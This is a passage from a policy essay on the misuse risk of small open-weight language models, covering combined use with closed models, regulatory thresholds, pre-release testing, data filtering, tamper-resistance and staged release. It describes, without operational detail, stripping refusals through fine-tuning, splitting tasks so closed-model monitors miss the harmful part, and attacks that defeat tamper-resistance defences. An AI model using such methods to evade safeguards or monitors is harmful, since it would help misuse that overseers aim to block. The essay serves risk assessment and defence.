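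Toh and Jain offer a sensible compromise in which training compute sets "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute can put a model in a stricter tier, but low compute can't exempt it from other tests. A distilled model with a dangerous skill would then not qualify for their most open tier, despite its small size.

### Can a model be judged on its own?

Combined use challenges the fourth premise most directly. Training on a closed model's harmless answers made an 8-billion-parameter model better at chemical weapons tasks, and help from a Claude 3 model roughly doubled Mistral 7B's success rate at producing flawed code. These results show that the premise is false as a general rule, because a developer who tested either small model alone would have underestimated what people could do with it. The evidence from the other methods is weaker. Proxy-tuning and guided decoding with small models improved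 closed models only slightly, and attacks found on a tiny model mostly failed on a larger open one.

Toh and Jain give another reason to doubt the premise. A safety test covers the model the developer releases, but other people can fine-tune it, merge it with other models or connect it to software tools. The test provides little information about these altered versions, and nobody is required to test them before use.

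An assessment of a small model also goes out of date when a more capable closed model is released, because people can then train the small model on the new model's outputs or use the two together. The small model's developer can't test for this in advance.

This does not make another small model dangerous if an existing one would work just as well in combination with a frontier model, so whether the failure of the fourth premise matters depends on the fifth.

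### Are stronger open models already available?

Open models are not far behind the closed frontier. Raschka measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

The lag depends on when someone measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Several earlier open flagship models were also two to six months behind at release, including Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

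Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months in October.

*How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train it on the questions by accident, so the private results may better reflect how well open models do on unfamiliar work.

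Even with the longest of these lags, very capable models are publicly available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

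Its successor, GLM-5.3, can also do real damage without help from a closed model. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, the model turned published fixes for six Firefox browser releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release.

A person who can run a model like this has little use for a weaker one, alone or in combination.

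### Better for whom?

The fifth premise is weaker for people with less hardware. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Someone with one gaming card can't run it at home. They could rent the hardware, but they would have to pay by the hour and would leave a payment record with the company that owns the machines.

For this person, a new small model should be compared with the best model that already runs on their own graphics card. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, which is borderline small, is a real improvement on the company's earlier small models for someone with a workstation, though it adds almost nothing for someone who can run Kimi.

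A larger model may also work less well in combination with a frontier model. Mixtral, for example, is larger than Mistral 7B but worked less well with Claude. We therefore can't tell from a ranking of models by ability whether a new small model adds anything to a combination.

These exceptions are fairly narrow. The new model has to be better at something harmful than every older small model, and the person has to be unable or unwilling to use a larger one. Most small releases are probably not much better than the best older ones at anything harmful, but a model with unusual training in biology or hacking could be.

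### A chain of small additions

Critics of the fifth premise raise the slippery-slope objection that many releases, each adding little, can together make small models dangerous. Defenders can answer that refusing to release the last model in the series would change nothing, because another developer would publish something similar within months. They can add that the developer that held back would lose its users, and the public would lose any good the model could have done.

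The effect of refusing to release small models depends on how many developers refuse. Suppose ten developers release small models at equal rates, together releasing one every two months. Each release advances small models by the same amount, and the tenth, after 20 months, is dangerous. If one developer stops, reaching the tenth release takes about 22 months, and if half stop, it takes 40.

So the defenders are largely right about a single developer, but less right about a rule that covers many developers. Even such a rule only delays the result in this example. The delay helps a lot if people use it to prepare, for instance by fixing software before attackers can find its flaws automatically, and it helps less against a harm for which nobody is preparing a defence.

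A developer that is well ahead of existing models can cause a delay by withholding a small model, for as long as its lead lasts. The fifth premise is therefore a poor defence for that developer, though it is a good one for a developer whose small model only matches existing ones, since withholding it wouldn't delay anything.

An American rule on its own could also leave the most capable open models available, because Raschka's figures show the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. His figures cover large models, but Alibaba's Qwen family makes the same problem likely for small ones.

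### What openness offers

A fair assessment also has to count what people would lose if small models were harder to release.

Research, including research on misuse, is a strong example. Angell and colleagues could compare how models represent prompts only because they had the weights, and Ball and colleagues needed the weights to study what happens inside a model when an attack works. A university can also rerun an experiment on a downloaded model years later, when a closed model may have changed or become unavailable.

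Open models give customers an alternative to a few large providers. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on an index of general ability, at 60 percent of the price. Toh and Jain add that open weights make it cheaper for new companies to enter the market and let people adapt models to languages and subjects that large providers neglect. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

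A model that runs locally can protect privacy better than any promise from a cloud provider. For example, a doctor can use one to summarise a patient's notes without sending them to another company. Local models also work without an internet connection. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones.

Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web. Mistral has released a small open classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Cisco has released open models that look for security flaws in code. An organisation can run such tools on private data and adjust them to its own needs.

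People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A criminal group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital takes longer. His argument is a good one against releasing a model with new hacking skills, but a weak one against releasing a small classifier that mainly helps people filter text.

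Small models provide many of these benefits, particularly those that depend on privacy, low cost or working offline, while large open models provide more of the dangerous capability. This is a good reason to keep checks on ordinary small releases light, even though the argument that small models are too weak to matter has serious gaps.

### The argument in law

Rules on AI mostly rely on the third premise, because training compute is easier to measure than danger. The main thresholds are:

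| Rule | What it measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute and type of output | 10<sup>23</sup> operations |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Training compute or capability | Presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and developer's revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million a year for the main duties |
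| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute and developer's revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million a year for the main duties |

The EU has the lowest thresholds. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language or certain other outputs. An 8-billion-parameter model exceeds that amount after training on about 2 trillion tokens, which means that many small models qualify.

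Developers of such models must document them, but Article 53 of the AI Act exempts a model from the main documentation duties if it has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. These rules come close to the argument that small models are low risk, because they treat an open model below the higher threshold more lightly unless the Commission has a reason to step in.

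A model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion training tokens to pass the higher threshold. That is a lot, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that training data per active parameter in open models had been growing about threefold a year. Some small models may therefore pass the threshold because their developers trained them on more data.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 2026, also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary as training becomes more efficient. Developers of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, according to a law firm's summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose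 AI models* (2025).

The EU deals with distillation only in part. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers have to count the computation they use to generate synthetic training data. Counting it was the second method in the earlier example, and it barely changed the total. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller version of a larger model also still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. This rule helps when a company shrinks its own model, but it is harder to apply to an outsider who trains a model on a closed model's answers.

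People who fine-tune someone else's model are mostly exempt from a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the duties apply only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. In the earlier example, the person who trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10 million tokens used about two millionths of that amount. A narrow distillation that taught the student a dangerous subject could easily fall below the threshold.

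New York's legislature tried to cover distillation more directly. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, included models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. This would have covered large commercial efforts but not a person improving one small model at home. The state later brought the act closer to California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold.

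A revenue threshold measures the developer's ability to comply rather than any property of the model. It spares universities and small companies, which makes sense for rules that require a lot of paperwork. It also means identical models can face different rules if only one developer's revenue exceeds the threshold.

The US federal government has been more concerned with the fifth premise. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open-weight models and, according to Toh and Jain, found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government prepare to monitor them and act as they improved. The NTIA looked at the marginal risk of open weights compared with closed models and other technology, so it treated a closed model mainly as an alternative to an open one. The executive order behind the study also focused on models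 with at least tens of billions of parameters, which left out many small ones.

None of these rules requires a developer to test a small open model together with a closed one. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model, it can consider the tools the model has access to, which might include another AI system. But to be designated, the model still has to match the most advanced models in capability or impact, and a small model that is useful only in combination with another model probably wouldn't.

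SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. A closed model that did the hard part of a split task might well have contributed materially, so its developer may have to take that risk into account. The developer of the small model that finished the task would have no duties under the law for that model, because its training took too little computation.

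## Judging and limiting the risk of a small open-weight release

No law requires developers of small open models to test them together with closed ones, but developers can choose to. They would need to do so before release, because a release can't be undone.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the best-documented test of this kind. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argued that a determined attacker would modify the model first, so they modified it themselves. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend a million dollars or more on computing to modify one.

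Researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained versions to be as good as possible at hacking and at biology relevant to weapons. The biology training raised biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The hacking training made little difference. No model in the study could complete any of the simulated network break-ins unaided, and most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly.

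OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. The second was with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the hostile training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to what open models could do in biology.

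OpenAI gave only gpt-oss the hostile training, so it probably underestimated rival models and overestimated how much risk the release would add. But OpenAI had limited training data and used fairly simple software tools, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. Even so, Casper and colleagues, writing mainly about models from 2025, knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release.

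### The smaller model and combined use

OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, and the 20-billion-parameter version counts as small here. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks and general test scores for both, but OpenAI did adversarial fine-tuning only on the larger one. Choosing only the larger one makes sense if people use each model by itself, since the smaller one would probably do worse.

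It makes less sense if people combine models. The smaller model scored 71.5 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, not far below the larger one's 80.1, and the two were about equal on competition maths when they could run code. But on a test of short factual questions, the smaller model got only 6.7 percent right, against the larger one's 16.8. The smaller model reasons fairly well but knows few facts, and a closed model could supply many of the missing ones.

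Wallace and colleagues knew that people could split tasks between models. They used a version of o3 without refusals to roughly estimate the most help someone could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up a request. The estimate doesn't show how much gpt-oss would help someone get that help from the closed model.

Outside experts made 22 recommendations about the study, and OpenAI acted on 11. It rejected a recommendation to calculate a combined score for open and closed models that took refusals into account. OpenAI replied that the score would reveal little about real malicious tasks, because most of the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, so closed models refused hardly any of them. This is a fair point about those questions, and a useful test of combined use needs tasks with some parts that closed models refuse.

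### A combined-use assessment

A developer could measure combined use by comparing three scores on the same tasks:

1. The new model alone.
2. The new model together with a current closed model, with the closed model's safeguards on.
3. The best existing open model together with the same closed model.

The marginal uplift is the difference between the last two:

$$V(\text{new} + \text{closed}) - V(\text{best existing} + \text{closed})$$

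As before, $V$ is the best result a person can get with those tools, whether they use one model or both. If the difference is negative, the marginal uplift is zero, because nobody has to use the new model. The tester should remove the refusals from both open models and put equal effort into training them further, including on the closed model's harmless answers. The "best" existing model is the one that works best with the closed model, which may not be the one that scores highest on its own.

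Suppose each task in a harmful category has a hard part that looks harmless and another part that closed models refuse. A closed model gets the hard part right 50 percent of the time. The best existing 8-billion-parameter model gets the hard part right 20 percent of the time and the refused part 60 percent. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the small model completes 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 percent of the tasks alone, and 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent with the closed model's help. Experts have said they would be seriously worried at 40 percent.

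Two developers each want to release a new 8-billion-parameter model. One is a generalist that gets the hard part right 20 percent of the time and the refused part right 62 percent of the time. The other is a specialist that scores 13 percent on the hard part and 92 percent on the refused part.

| | Alone | With today's closed model | With a later closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing 8B model | 12% | 30% | 54% |
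| New generalist | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| New specialist | 12% | 46% | 83% |

Releasing the generalist looks acceptable. It gains 19 points from working with today's closed model, but people can already reach 30 percent without it, so its release adds only one point and the total stays below 40 percent. Releasing the specialist adds 16 points and takes the total past 40 percent, so its developer should hold it back or change it. Testing each model alone would have shown no difference between them.

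The developer would need many tasks to measure such differences. With 1,000 tasks for each pair, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the generalist's one-point difference could easily be due to chance, while the specialist's 16-point difference could not.

The specialist's 16 points apply only to people who can't run a better large model, so a developer should repeat the comparison for people with different hardware.

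Small developers can't easily afford all this, but public bodies could measure the existing models once for everyone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government test of Moonshot's large open model. Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model the testers had tried, but well behind the leading American closed models. NIST, which houses the American testers, says this estimate is less certain than those for other models because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks. Similar tests of small models, both alone and combined with closed models, would give their developers a baseline.

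### When a stronger closed model appears

In the last column of the table, a new closed model gets the hard part right 90 percent of the time. The generalist and the closed model together now complete 56 percent of the tasks, well above the level that worried the experts. The generalist's developer did nothing wrong, and withholding the generalist would have made little difference, because the best existing model now reaches 54 percent.

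The specialist's marginal uplift grows from 16 to 29 points. In this example, marginal uplift is the closed model's success rate on the hard part multiplied by the new model's advantage on the refused part, so any advantage a small model has over its rivals matters more as closed models improve.

Current guidance doesn't fully deal with this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, lists changes that should lead a developer to test a model again, including new training data, new software tools and a different form of release. All of them are changes to the developer's own model or how it is released, so a competitor's new closed model wouldn't count. The framework does advise developers to review from time to time whether growing capabilities call for a different threshold. But it also recommends simpler evaluations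 for models well below the frontier, and a simple test of the specialist alone would have missed the problem.

Repeating the assessment after release can only warn people about a danger, so it would help to estimate the effect of future closed models before release. One way is to give the small model correct answers to all the harmless parts and see how often it finishes the task. The existing model would score 60 percent, the generalist 62 and the specialist 92. No future closed model could raise these scores by doing those parts. This test is cheap to run and doesn't require a closed model, but it doesn't account for distillation, which could make the small model better at the refused part.

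### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can make a model less useful for misuse by removing dangerous material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents related to dangerous biology. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats.

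The effect of filtering was unusually hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, far more than earlier protections had withstood, and the models still resisted learning the subject. That training took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, though, so the computing required wouldn't by itself stop an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material may be a bigger obstacle. The biology text they used came from a project that cost more than $200,000.

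The filtered models could still use information in a prompt. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a summary of a relevant paper with each question. An additional defence made the models worse at using such text, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned them.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That argument is weaker when the information comes from a closed model, which can explain a paper and adapt its answer to the user's problem. Filtering may be more effective against distillation, because Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that a closed model's harmless answers work partly by helping a student model use what it already knows, and a filtered student knows less. Neither study tested a filtered model together with a closed one.

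Partial filtering seems to do much less. OpenAI cut some of gpt-oss's biology data by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared it with a similar model trained without that cut.

The evidence on hacking comes from a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so removing the material eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3.

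The cuts made more difference to marginal uplift. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the version without cuts would have become the best of these open models at hacking, while the released version did not. The figures don't show whether further training could restore the lost ability.

Hacking may also be harder to filter out than biology. A programmer who fixes security flaws needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how well filtering can separate the two. Filtering can't fix a problem found in a finished model unless the developer can pay to train the model again. It also makes the model less useful to biologists and security workers.

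### Making weights hard to alter

Another approach is to train a finished model so that its safeguards are hard to remove. This would suit small developers better than filtering, because they could apply it to models they already have.

The results so far are discouraging. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two such protections, TAR and SEAM, which are meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. They got round both without any fine-tuning, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The protected models had mostly complied with fewer than 10 percent of harmful requests, but under attack they complied with between 16 and 96 percent, depending on the model and the protection. An AI judge counted these answers as harmful, which doesn't mean they would have worked.

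Kuo and colleagues say these protections fail because they suppress a model's answers but leave its knowledge in place. They developed an additional defence that lowered the attacks' success rates but left them well above zero. *TamperBench* (2026) covers a wider range of attacks, including hostile fine-tuning. In its tests of 21 open-weight models and nine attacks, current defences of this kind mostly failed.

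These protections also make the model less useful to ordinary users. TAR resisted the attacks better than SEAM but lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a general knowledge test from 68.0 to 47.4 percent. SEAM lowered it to 63.0 percent. Both also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A developer has little reason to accept a loss as large as TAR's when one skilled person can remove the protection and share the unprotected model with everyone else.

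### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also offer a model on its own servers before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which customers could use from 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. Z.ai first let selected security organisations test GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users through an API, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

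Casper and colleagues recommend staged release because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and improve their safeguards while they can still change their plans. It also gives defenders time to fix flaws that the model can find. But there is little evidence that staged release reduces misuse. Someone who knows the weights will be available in 12 days can wait, and is unlikely to reveal a harmful plan on the developer's servers in the meantime.

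Watching customers also reveals little about combined use, because the small model's developer and the closed model's provider each see only the part of a task that their own model does. Staged release would be more useful if the two companies used the time to test their models together. The closed provider could supply a version of its model that does not refuse requests, as OpenAI did for its own study, so the test would show what might happen if the safeguards failed.

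A developer could keep a worrying model on its servers permanently, or let only approved people download it. Keeping a small model on servers would give up privacy and offline use, which are among its main benefits. Approved downloads would preserve those benefits for approved users, but independent researchers and small companies might struggle to get approval. A single approved user could also leak the weights.

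### Strengthening safeguards on closed models

These measures apply only to new small models. A closed model's provider can also reduce what people achieve by combining that model with small models they have already downloaded, because the provider still controls the closed model.

In the example, the later closed model raised the existing 8-billion-parameter model's score to 54 percent. Suppose the provider learned to recognise and block half of the requests that came from split tasks. In those cases the small model would have to do the hard part itself, and would get it right 20 percent of the time. The combined score would fall to 33 percent, below the level that worried the experts. The generalist's score would fall to 34 percent, but the specialist's would still be 47 percent, so the provider's safeguards wouldn't make up for a careless release.

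Blocking half of such requests is plausible but not easy. One monitor described earlier caught about two thirds of split attacks in a test, but real misuse is probably harder to find. Blocking also doesn't stop people from using a small model that has already been trained on the closed model's answers.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that closed providers could filter their own training data too, and give only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge. This would keep some dangerous facts from other customers without making the model refuse whole subjects. Filtering wouldn't prevent task splitting when the closed model contributes only ordinary programming or chemistry.

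A closed provider can also assess combined use itself before a launch by testing the best small open model with its new model and with its old one. In the example, the score rises from 30 percent with the old model to 54 percent with the new one, and the provider is responsible for that 24-point increase. It can then delay the launch, limit access to some abilities or improve its monitoring. If it discovers the problem after launch, it can still limit access or improve monitoring.

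The provider would pay for the extra testing and monitoring, and lose some sales. Its customers would lose privacy and have some requests wrongly refused.
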